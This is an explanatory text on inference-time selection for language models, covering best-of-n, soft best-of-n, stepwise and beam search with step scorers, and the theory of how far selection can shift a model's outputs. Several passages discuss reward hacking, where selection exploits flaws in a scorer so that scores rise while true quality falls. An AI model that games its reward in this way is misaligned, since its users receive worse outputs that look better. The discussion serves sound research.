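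Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between two maxima. Among *n* drafts, about *np* are right and *n*(1 − *p*) are wrong, and the procedure succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w for correct and wrong answers and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of *n* scores from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln *n*). As *n* grows, the term with σ grows too, while the mean stays where it was. If wrong answers score lower on average but vary more, a few draws help and many draws hurt. The two maxima meet at about

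*n*\* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

With μ_c = 2, σ_c = 1, μ_w = 0 and σ_w = 1.5, *n*\* is e⁸, or about 3,000.

This formula leaves out *p*, which matters a lot when right answers are rare. If one answer in 1,000 is right, 3,000 drafts contain about three right answers. The best of those three will score about 2.8, while the best of the 2,997 wrong ones will score about 5.3. A scorer that works well when half the answers are right can therefore be useless when right answers are rare.

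Yano and colleagues distinguish four patterns as *n* grows: accuracy can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A second draw helps if a random right answer usually outscores a random wrong one. The long-run trend depends on whether right or wrong answers have the higher extreme scores. Even when right answers have the higher extremes, the chance of error falls only as a power of *n* in the normal case, whereas with a perfect checker it falls exponentially. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same four patterns for a broader class of selection methods. Reward hacking usually means that the score keeps rising while the true quality falls.

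One remedy is to stop early. Yano and colleagues fit two normal distributions to the drafts' scores, treat the one with the higher mean as the right answers, and estimate *n*\* from the fit. This doesn't require known correct answers, but it does require enough right answers among the drafts to form a visible group, which is missing when success is rare.

Another remedy limits how far selection can move from the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a regularised version with a parameter *M*. It behaves roughly like best-of-*n* with at most *M* draws, so its performance doesn't decline as *n* grows further. The justification is that outputs with low probability under the base model are more prone to reward hacking. However, the same limit makes the method unlikely to return a correct answer whose probability is far below 1/*M*,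 even when *n* is large.

### Soft best-of-n

Ordinary best-of-*n* always takes the top score, even if it leads by a hair. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* replaces this rule with a random choice. The program draws *n* outputs as before and returns output *i* with probability

e^(*r*ᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ e^(*r*ⱼ/λ),

where *r*ᵢ is its score and λ is a temperature. This is the softmax function again, applied to the scores of whole texts. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the program returns the first output 73% of the time, the second 27% and the third less than 0.1%. As λ approaches 0 the method turns into ordinary best-of-*n*, and as λ becomes very large it turns into plain sampling.

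With λ fixed, more draws bring the output distribution closer to a target in which each text's probability is proportional to P(*y* | *x*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ). The paper proves that the KL divergence between the target and the actual distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*. For scores between 0 and 1, it is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/*n*. At λ = 0.5, 100 draws bring this bound down to 0.014 nats. At λ = 0.1, reaching the same bound takes about 400,000 draws, because the target then puts much more weight on rare, high-scoring texts.

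So λ controls how strongly the scores count, and increasing *n* no longer pushes the choice towards more extreme scores without limit. This is an advantage over the ordinary version if the scorer is unreliable. But a wrong answer with a very high score still gets a large weight. The program also still returns one of its *n* drafts, so no output becomes more than *n* times as probable.

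## Why choosing at every step multiplies the reach

A program that returns one of *n* complete drafts can make an output at most *n* times as probable as it is under the base model. If the program instead chooses among several drafts at each step, every step can raise the probability by a similar factor, and these factors multiply.

### A solution in twenty steps

Suppose a solution has 20 steps and, after any correct beginning, the base model proposes a right next step with probability 0.1. A step is right if the solution can still succeed after it. There may be several such steps, and 0.1 is their combined probability. A complete draft then succeeds with probability 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, so best-of-*n* needs about 10²⁰ drafts, or 2 × 10²¹ steps.

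If the program has a perfect step scorer, which always distinguishes right steps from wrong ones, it can draft the first step until the scorer accepts a draft, keep that draft, and move on to the second step. A step with probability *p* takes 1/*p* drafts on average, here 10, so the whole 20-step solution takes about 200. The standard deviation is 42, and most runs need between 120 and 280 drafts.

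Many programs draft a fixed number of candidates per step, because a computer can generate them all at once. With *k* candidates, the chance that none of them is right is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The program succeeds only if all *T* steps have at least one right candidate, so

P(success) = [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ]ᵀ.

| Candidates per step | Steps of text | Chance of success | Chance if complete drafts use the same amount of text |
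|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.02% | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 16 | 320 | 1.7% | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 32 | 640 | 50% | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 64 | 1,280 | 98% | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

Drafting exactly ten candidates per step produces as much text as drafting until one is accepted does on average, but it completes a 20-step solution only about once in 5,000 runs. A program that drafts a fixed number can't draft more at an unlucky step, and unless it can backtrack, one step without an acceptable candidate ruins the whole solution. Still, the number it needs per step grows slowly with the solution's length. For a 95% chance of success, it needs 57 candidates per step for 20 steps and 79 for 200 steps. Over the same range, the number of complete drafts that best-of-*n* needs rises from about 10²⁰ to 10²⁰⁰.

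In this example, redrafting each step until it is accepted produces the same distribution of outputs as redrafting whole solutions until one is accepted. Both return each correct solution as often as it occurs among the base model's correct solutions. Beirami and colleagues show that drafting until a draft passes produces a distribution with a KL divergence of ln(1/*p*) from the base model, where *p* is the probability that a draft passes. For whole solutions, that is ln 10²⁰, or 46 nats. For single steps, it is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which adds up to 46 nats over twenty steps. Drafting step by step therefore reaches the same divergence while generating 10¹⁹ times less text.

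### A safe that clicks

*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1996) describes a faulty safe whose dials click when they reach the right setting. With ten dials of 100 settings each, the safe has 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combinations. A burglar who can only try the handle has to test half of them on average, but one who hears the clicks needs about 50 tries per dial, or about 500 in all.

The biologist Richard Dawkins made a similar point about evolution in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), where he calls the process cumulative selection. His program starts with a random string of 28 characters and makes many copies of it, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles "Methinks it is like a weasel", then copies that one and repeats the process. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, random typing would produce the phrase about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. The program produces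 it quickly because every generation starts from the best string of the previous one.

Dawkins's program scores complete strings, not unfinished ones. It needs a score that rises with each correct letter, just as the burglar needs a click for each correct dial. If the score stayed at zero until the whole phrase was right, the program would have no basis for choosing between copies. Its scorer also contains the answer, since it compares every copy with the finished phrase. Natural selection has no such target, as Dawkins stressed, and neither does a search for an unknown proof. The scorer in such a search has to detect progress without a finished proof to compare against.

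### The same amount of text, spent in two ways

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple form of stepwise selection called blockwise best-of-*K*. The program draws *K* continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the base model, keeps the one with the highest step score, and repeats until the text ends. If one block is long enough to hold the whole answer, the method is ordinary best-of-*n*.

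The limit on its reach follows from the argument for best-of-*n*. Let the output *y* consist of the steps *s*₁, …, *s*_T, and let the program draft *k* candidates for each. The argument applies to each step separately, so selection raises the probability of a step, given those before it, by at most a factor of *k*. By the chain rule, the probabilities of the steps multiply, so

*Q*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *k*ᵀ × P(*y* | *x*).

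The limit on how much selection can multiply the probability of a single output also applies to the total probability of all successful outputs, because it holds for each one. Writing 32 complete drafts of a 20-step solution takes 640 steps of text, as does writing 32 candidates at each of the 20 steps. Choosing among complete drafts can make an output at most 32 times as probable, while choosing at every step can make it up to 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as probable.

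There is a similar bound for the KL divergence. The divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Choosing among *k* drafts adds at most ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k* each time, so

KL divergence ≤ *T* × [ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*].

If outputs differ in length, *T* is the average number of blocks. Beirami and colleagues prove this bound, and Mudgal and colleagues use it in their experiments. The bound is 2.5 nats for 32 complete drafts and 50 nats for 32 candidates at each of 20 steps. Best-of-*n* would need about 10²² complete drafts to reach a bound of 50 nats. According to Beirami and colleagues, the difference arises because blockwise selection in effect scores an exponentially large number of complete sequences.

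A procedure must move at least about 46 nats of KL divergence from the model's distribution to make an event with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ almost certain, and at least 22 nats to give it a 50% chance. Picking one of 32 complete drafts can't come close to either figure, however good the scorer is. But the bounds also hold for useless scorers. Random scores leave the distribution unchanged, and a scorer with a systematic bias can shift it many nats towards bad text.

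Mudgal and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, using a step scorer trained to predict the value of an unfinished response. In one test, the only aim was a long response, so there was no doubt about what counted as good. Choosing among six candidates per block gave nearly the same length and KL divergence as choosing among 50 complete drafts. The formula makes this plausible, since it gives a bound of 2.9 nats both for three blocks with six candidates each and for 50 complete drafts. A second scorer with much noisier predictions did not do well in this test when it chose between blocks.

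When the aim was helpful and harmless replies, blockwise selection improved considerably on the base model but did not match best-of-*n*. The experiments also stayed below a KL divergence of 10 nats, because the model shows clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that. In this kind of work, a large divergence may mean the model is losing abilities it had before. The results therefore support the idea that stepwise selection reduces the number of drafts needed at small divergences, but they don't test whether a learned scorer remains useful at 46 nats.

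### What the theorems prove

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, count how many times a program has to call the model, where each call produces one token. Their step scorer, which they call a process verifier, accepts an unfinished text if at least one continuation would make it acceptable, and rejects it otherwise.

In their Proposition 1, the model writes *D* random bits, and the only acceptable output is a string of *D* zeros. One string in 2ᴰ is right and each takes *D* model calls, so drawing complete strings until one is right takes 2ᴰ × *D* calls on average. With the process verifier, the program redraws each bit until it gets a zero, which takes an average of two calls per bit, or 2*D* in all. For *D* = 20, the average is 40 calls with the process verifier and about 21 million when drawing complete strings.

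This result compares only two particular procedures, and anyone who knew the task could write the zeros directly. Theorem 1 covers every possible procedure, but on a task that Botta and colleagues designed to be hard. The output must be a string that the model can produce and must contain an even number of ones. The model writes the first *D* − 1 bits at random and then adds whichever last bit makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence of *D* − 1 bits, when it makes the number even. A program can find the secret sequence only by trying it, since the model's behaviour after any other beginning gives no hint of it.

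This takes at least 2^(*D*−1) calls on average, according to the theorem. A program that tries the possible beginnings in random order will find the secret after about half of them, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Either way, the average number of calls doubles with every added bit.

The process verifier wouldn't help with this task, because it accepts any beginning that can be continued to give an even number of ones, and every beginning can. A scorer that estimated the model's own chance of success from each beginning would lead the program to the solution in about 2*D* calls, because that chance is zero as soon as one bit differs from the secret. The theorem therefore proves that some tasks are hard without the right guidance, but not that every perfect checker of unfinished text provides it.

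A more general comparison comes from Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. If outputs either succeed or fail, their target distribution P\* is the base model's distribution restricted to successful outputs. They define two coefficients, which they call coverage (the word has nothing to do with the share of problems solved):

sequence-level coverage = the maximum of P\*(*y* | *x*) / P(*y* | *x*) over all outputs *y*,

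step-level coverage = the maximum of P\*(*s*_t | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1}) / P(*s*_t | *x*, *s*₁, …, *s*_{t−1}) over all steps and all beginnings.

In the 20-step example, sequence-level coverage is 10²⁰ and step-level coverage is 10. With *T* steps, sequence-level coverage can be 2ᵀ or more even when step-level coverage is at most 2, as in Botta and colleagues' Proposition 1. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the time needed to sample complete outputs grows in proportion to sequence-level coverage. If the values of unfinished texts are known exactly, sampling step by step takes time proportional to the number of steps times step-level coverage, ignoring logarithmic factors.

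They also prove that a program must depend on sequence-level coverage if it only has scores for complete outputs. Suppose the base model draws uniformly from all bit strings of some length, and a random fraction 10/*C* of the strings earn a reward, set so that sequence-level coverage is at most *C*. A program that checks *C*/40 strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding one that earns the reward. If it finds none, its observations are the same as in a task with no rewarded strings, so they give no information about where to put more probability. The number of checks needed to approximate the target distribution therefore has to grow in proportion to *C*. The proof relies on the reward being all-or-nothing and having no pattern. A score that gave credit for each correct character, as in Dawkins's program, would provide much more information.

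### What a perfect step scorer would have to do

A perfect step scorer greatly reduces the amount of drafting, but computing its scores may be as hard as the original problem. Botta and colleagues illustrate this with the knapsack problem, which requires choosing numbers from a list that add up exactly to a given total. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but finding one is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves all cases in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A perfect process verifier would show, after each choice, whether the remaining numbers could still make up the total. Anyone who had it could solve the problem by going through the list once, so computing the verifier's answers must be about as hard as solving the problem.

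Rohatgi and colleagues also note that exact values are usually intractable to compute. People instead train a network on sampled completions to predict the values, or use a rough measure of progress.

The kind of score also affects which successful outputs a program returns. For example, if a model writes three random bits and every string except 111 counts as a success, sampling until success gives each of the seven successful strings a probability of 1/7. A program with Botta and colleagues' process verifier accepts any first two bits, because a zero can still follow. If these are 11, it has to end with a zero, so 110 gets a probability of 1/4 and each of the other six strings gets 1/8. The program can correct this by weighting each choice by its value, which is the chance of success from that point. The value is 1 after a first bit of 0 and 3/4 after a 1, so the program starts with 0 in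 four cases out of seven, and all seven strings again come out equally often. The distortion hardly matters to someone who only wants one correct proof, but it matters more to someone who wants a varied set of correct answers in the proportions the base model would give them.

### The least likely step

The 20-step example is favourable because its steps are all equally likely. If step *t* has the probability *p*_t, a program with a perfect step scorer needs on average

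1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*_T

step drafts. Best-of-*n* needs about 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_T) complete drafts. The product is the same for every solution with a joint probability of 10⁻²⁰, but the sum can vary widely:

| Probabilities of the 20 right steps | Joint probability | Step drafts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.1 | 10⁻²⁰ | 200 |
| Ten at 0.5, ten at 0.02 | 10⁻²⁰ | 520 |
| Nineteen at about 0.18, one at 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 million |
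| Nineteen at 0.5, one at 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻²⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |

For a given joint probability and number of steps *T*, the sum of 1/*p* over the steps is smallest when all steps are equally likely. The least likely step always determines the sum's rough size, because the sum is at least 1/*p* for that step and at most *T* times as much. Step-level coverage is a maximum over steps for the same reason. The limit near 1/*n* therefore reappears at each step as a limit near 1/*k*, since *k* candidates will typically include a given step only if its probability is about 1/*k* or more. Stepwise selection can assemble a very improbable proof from moderately unusual steps. But if the proof depends on one idea that the model proposes once in 10¹² attempts, the program still needs about 10¹² drafts at that step, however easy the others are.

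The chance of a right step, *p*_t, can also change along the way, because it depends on the text selected so far, which may be unlike anything the model tends to write. Botta and colleagues found signs that unfamiliar beginnings cause models to make more mistakes. If *p*_t fell from 0.1 to 0.01 halfway through the 20-step solution, the expected number of drafts would rise from 200 to 1,100.

When each step is a single token, the program can get around the limit by trying every token in the vocabulary instead of waiting for the model to propose the right one. Botta and colleagues point out that a perfect process verifier then needs at most one check per vocabulary token at each position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 500-token answer takes at most 25 million checks, however improbable the answer is, provided that its probability isn't zero. Trying every option is infeasible for longer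 steps, because a line of 20 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions. For those steps, the program has to rely on the model's proposals.

### How large a step should be

The size of a step determines where a procedure falls between best-of-*n* and selecting at every opportunity. Suppose the program in the 20-step example groups several steps into a block and scores only whole blocks. The program then redrafts each block until every step in it is right.

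| Steps per block | Probability of a right block | Block drafts to score | Steps of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 400,000 | 2 million |
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

With a perfect scorer, smaller steps are always better here, and they even require fewer scores. Real scorers have more difficulty with small steps. Hardly anyone could tell from the words "Consider the" whether a proof will work, and if a scorer rates all candidates about the same, the choice is left to chance. A complete line contains a claim that the scorer can assess.

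Mudgal and colleagues compared block sizes of up to 32 tokens in their test of helpful and harmless replies. They didn't test longer blocks because the saving over best-of-*n* would have disappeared. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate against the base model for the same KL divergence. One likely reason is that a learned scorer has little basis for telling short blocks apart. Using small blocks moves a program further from the base model for the same amount of generated text, but less of that movement may be useful.

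Dividing a step into smaller ones can also make a rare idea easier to find. A line with a probability of 10⁻⁶ may consist of six phrases, each with a probability of 0.1 given the phrases before it. If the scorer can identify the right phrase each time, the program needs about 60 phrase drafts instead of about a million drafts of the whole line. If the scorer can't identify the right phrases until the line is complete, the program still needs about a million drafts.

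## Beam search, by model probability and by an outside score

At each step, beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, the beam. This number is usually called the beam width.

The name "beam search" covers two procedures that score partial text differently. The classic version, which goes back to speech recognition in the 1970s, uses the model's own probability, so the search moves towards unusually probable text. The version now common for reasoning problems uses a separate scorer to rate each step, and it can reach text that the base model would almost never produce.

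### The classic algorithm

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the algorithm for neural machine translation (NMT). With a beam width of *B*, it runs like this:

1. Start with an empty output.
2. Run the model once on each unfinished text in the beam, and multiply the text's joint probability by the probability of every possible next token.
3. Keep the *B* texts with the highest joint probability. A finished text competes with the others but gets no further tokens.
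4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the most probable text in the beam is a finished one, and return it.

With a width of 1, this is greedy decoding. A width of 2 is enough to find some texts that greedy decoding misses. Suppose the prompt is "She moved to" and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

| First word | Probability | Likeliest second words | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | city (0.3), coast (0.25) | 0.15, 0.125 |
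| New | 0.4 | York (0.9), Zealand (0.06) | 0.36, 0.024 |
| Paris | 0.1 | and (0.5) | 0.05 |

Greedy decoding takes "the" because it is the most likely first word, and ends up with "the city", which has a probability of 0.15. A beam of 2 keeps "the" and "New" and drops "Paris". It then compares all the two-word phrases that start with either word and finds "New York", which has a probability of 0.36.

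Dropping "Paris" did no harm here, since nothing that begins with it can have a probability above 0.1. In longer texts, a dropped beginning may well lead to the most probable output, so beam search is not guaranteed to find it. Xiao and Zhu note that a width of 2 to 5 is usually enough and that wider beams often improve the output little.

Classic beam search involves no random sampling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 5, the program compares 250,000 extensions at every position, including the rarest tokens. It considers far more options than a program that samples a few drafts, but it keeps only the five most probable, so it almost always discards the rare ones. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as a search of a thin, high-probability region of the tree. That suits their purpose of finding memorised passages, which have a high probability, but an unusual proof would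 lie outside the region.

### Loops and empty translations

Holtzman and colleagues measured how far beam search moves the output. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents by up to 200 tokens, and they measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal per token. Text from beam search with a beam width of 16 had a perplexity of 1.48 (0.39 nats per token), while human text had a perplexity of 12.38 (2.52 nats per token). At these rates, 200 tokens of beam search text have a total surprisal of 78 nats and 200 tokens of human text have 503, so the beam search text is about 10¹⁸⁴ times more probable under the model. This is too probable for the typical set, and the text lies well outside it.

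Much of it was also useless. In 29% of the passages, the text ended in a loop that repeated some phrase at least three times, compared with 0.28% for human text and 74% for greedy decoding. One continuation of a story about unicorns repeated the name of a Mexican university until it reached the length limit. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. After three copies of a sentence, a fourth is a reasonable prediction, so choices that each make sense given the preceding text can produce a worthless passage.

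Machine translation is less prone to loops, because the source sentence limits what can come next. Stahlberg and Byrne found a different failure there, using a program that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It starts from the result of beam search and explores the tree one branch at a time. Since adding tokens can only lower a text's joint probability, it can abandon any unfinished text that is already less probable than the most probable complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100.

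| Search | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam of 10 | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Suppose a good translation has 25 tokens, counting the marker that ends it, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6. Its joint probability is 0.6²⁵, or about 1 in 350,000. The empty translation contains only the end marker. If the model gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to stopping immediately, the empty translation is 3.5 times as probable as the good one. This advantage grows with sentence length, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable output was nearly always empty.

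A beam of 10 produces reasonable translations because it happens to miss the empty translation, even when that is the most probable output. At the first position, at least ten tokens are likely to be more probable than the end marker, so the program drops the empty translation before the other candidates grow long enough to become less probable than it.

Dividing the log-probability by the text's length is a common remedy. On the half of the test set where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the comparison, exact search with this correction produced translations of about the right length and a BLEU of 36.4. Ordinary beam search with a beam of 10 and no correction scored 37.0, so exact search did no better even with the correction.

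### Why small beams worked

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that small beams do achieve. For greedy decoding, they start from the log-probability and subtract a penalty:

ln P(*y* | *x*) − λ × Σ_t (*u*_t − *m*_t)².

Here *u*_t is the surprisal of the token chosen at position *t*, and *m*_t is the lowest surprisal available there. Maximising the objective gives exact search when λ is zero and greedy decoding as λ grows without limit. A similar objective for sets of texts gives beam search.

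In the example with 25 tokens, the empty translation has a surprisal of 11.5 nats in a single token, 11 more than the likeliest token at that position. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is about 12, which raises its total to 23.6. The good translation has a surprisal of 12.8 nats and gets no penalty if each of its tokens is the likeliest available, so its total is now much lower.

Small beams thus favour text whose surprisal is spread evenly. In English–French translation, BLEU fell from 36.42 with a beam of 5 to 32.83 with 100 and 14.66 with 500. With penalties for uneven surprisal added to the score, a beam of 500 still reached about 36. The match with beam search in the limit holds by construction, so the better evidence is that a moderate penalty also kept BLEU high with wide beams. Meister and colleagues connect this to the psycholinguistic hypothesis that people prefer sentences with evenly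 spread information. Their experiments support it for translation, where the source fixes most of the content.

The same preference hurts when a proof depends on one surprising idea. A narrow beam will usually drop a step with a surprisal of 12 nats immediately, even if every later step would have been easy.

### What still applies to recent models

The figures on loops and empty translations come from GPT-2 and from translation systems of about 2018, so they are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail in these ways. In Stahlberg and Byrne's tests, a larger translation model reduced the share of empty translations to 25.8%.

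Beam search by model probability favours high-probability text in both older and newer models. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes flat and repetitive output to maximising probability, and calls this the "likelihood trap". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, recommends beam search for tasks with a predictable output length, such as translation and summarisation, and considers it less suited to dialogue or stories. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that larger models wouldn't solve this problem, because people avoid stating the obvious and so keep choosing words that are not the most predictable.

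### Beam search with a step scorer

In the newer version, a step is usually a line or a block of reasoning that the program samples from the base model. With *K* candidates per step and a beam of *b*, it works as follows:

1. Draft *K* versions of the first step.
2. Score them and keep the best *b*.
3. Draft *K*/*b* versions of the next step from each survivor, which gives *K* candidates again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then choose among them.

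With *K* = 8 and *b* = 2, for example, the eight opening steps might score 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.52, 0.45, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.08. The program keeps the first two and drafts four continuations of each. The continuations of the 0.81 step score 0.55, 0.40, 0.38 and 0.20, and those of the 0.74 step score 0.88, 0.79, 0.61 and 0.35. The program then keeps the texts at 0.88 and 0.79, which both continue the 0.74 step, and drops the 0.81 step. With a beam of 1, it would have kept only the 0.81 step at the start and never drafted either of those texts.

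The program also discards the opening that scored 0.70. That opening may have had the best continuation of all, but the program drafts nothing from it, so no later result can correct its score. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which beam search discards the right path even though the scorer's values contain no estimation error. This can happen, for example, because a value is an average over continuations, so a beginning that reliably leads to mediocre results can outrank one that occasionally leads to an excellent result.

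### What K and b control

*K* determines how much text the program generates, and *b* determines how it divides that text between different beginnings. If *b* equals *K*, the program drops nothing, and the method is best-of-*K*. If *b* is 1, the method is blockwise best-of-*K*.

The ratio *K*/*b* limits how improbable an output the search can find. Among the *K* opening drafts, a given first step *s*₁ appears *K* × P(*s*₁ | *x*) times on average. The program keeps at most all of these copies, and each copy it keeps gets *K*/*b* new drafts. After *T* steps, the expected number of copies of a complete output *y* among the candidates is therefore at most

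*K* × (*K*/*b*)^(*T*−1) × P(*y* | *x*),

and the probability of returning *y* can't be larger than that. For the 20-step solution in which each right step has a probability of 0.1, a program with a perfect step scorer and 32 candidates per step has these chances of success:

| Texts kept (*b*) | Drafts from each | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 30% |
| 4 | 8 | below 5% |
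| 8 | 4 | below 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

All five versions generate the same 640 steps of text. With eight texts in the beam, each right text gets four drafts of its next step, of which 0.4 are right on average, so the right texts soon disappear. Wrong texts then fill the free places and use up their share of the drafts. If each draft is right with probability *p*, the program needs about 1/*p* or more drafts per text (*K*/*b*) to sustain a line of right steps.

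A wider beam protects against the scorer's mistakes. With a perfect scorer, keeping one text would be enough. Suppose there is always a right candidate, and the scorer ranks a right one first in 70% of cases and among the top four in 98%. Over 20 steps, a beam of 1 has a 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%, chance of keeping a right text throughout. A beam of 4 has at least a 0.98²⁰, or 67%, chance. However, for the same *K*, a larger *b* shortens the search's reach.

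### The same search with two different scores

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested step-level beam search with both kinds of score on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three models from 2024 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the widest setting, they generated 16 candidates per step and kept four, ranking them either by the model's own perplexity on the text so far or by a separate network's estimate of whether the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with a single sample and with the widest beam.

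| Model | Own probability: single sample | Own probability: beam of 4 | Step scorer: single sample | Step scorer: beam of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Ranking by the model's own probability brought no benefit, although it used many times as much text. The drops for Llama and Mistral are less certain, since the standard errors at a beam of 4 are 3.4 and 2.7 points. Dalal and colleagues examined 25 biology questions that Mistral got right with a single sample but wrong with the beam. The beam's wrong answers consistently had the better perplexity, so ranking by probability favored the wrong answers. In 44% of all selections in biology, the top two candidates scored so closely that the choice was nearly random.

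The step scorer improved all three models, especially the weakest. But the comparison is with one sample, not with 16 complete drafts, so it doesn't show that choosing at every step beats best-of-*n*. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with step-scored beam search was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics data sets, but that result doesn't show an advantage over best-of-*n* either.

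### Against best-of-n at equal budgets

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 competition mathematics problems. They trained the step scorer on rollouts to predict the base model's chance of success from each unfinished solution. The budget, up to 256, was the number of complete drafts for best-of-*n* and the number of candidates *K* for beam search. Each surviving text got four drafts of its next step in one setting and √*K* in another. (Their "beam width" is this number of drafts, not the number of texts kept.) Both methods added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total.

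With small budgets, beam search clearly beat best-of-*n*. As the budget grew, its lead shrank, and it often fell behind. Snell and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the step scorer that a stronger search exploits. If each text gets four drafts, raising *K* from 16 to 256 raises the bound on reach by a factor of 16, just as it does for best-of-*n*. The program follows more lines in parallel but doesn't choose more strictly at each step.

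The results depended on problem difficulty as much as on budget. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples and compared the methods at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with four drafts per surviving text. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-*n* did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search consistently did better than best-of-*n*. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

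Choosing the best method for each difficulty level nearly matched or beat best-of-*n* with a quarter of the generations, for example 16 instead of 64. This reduction comes from adapting the method to the problem, not from beam search alone, and does not include the compute used to estimate difficulty.

The results on levels 3 and 4 fit the idea that stepwise selection helps when complete successes are uncommon. It didn't help on level 5, where they were rarest. Either the model hardly ever proposed some necessary step or the scorer didn't rate it highly, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Lookahead search, which tried to improve the scores by drafting up to three further steps before rating a candidate, generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget.

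### TreeBoN

*TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) applies the same scheme to ordinary replies, which have no single correct answer. It divides the maximum length into four equal segments. It drafts 128 first segments, then repeatedly keeps the best 32 and drafts four continuations of each until the replies are complete. A reward model then picks the final reply. The method generates the same total amount of text as best-of-128.

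Reward models usually learn from complete replies, and Qiu and colleagues found that their scores for the first third of a reply had little correlation with those for the whole. So they scored unfinished replies with a second language model, trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to make preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. The score compares its probabilities with those of the original model:

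score = Σ_k (1/*k*) × ln [ P_DPO(*y*_k | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{k−1}) / P(*y*_k | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*_{k−1}) ].

The opening of a reply affects the score most, because a token that the DPO model makes twice as probable adds 0.69 at the first position but only 0.014 at the fiftieth.

The experiments used models based on Llama 3 8B and 100 prompts per data set, with GPT-4 as the judge. TreeBoN's replies beat those of best-of-128 up to 65% of the time on TutorEval, a set of questions about textbooks, and 62% to 64% of the time on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, TreeBoN's solve rate was 9 percentage points higher at a maximum length of 576 tokens. Part of the advantage may come from the DPO model, which best-of-*n* didn't use, rather than from the tree.

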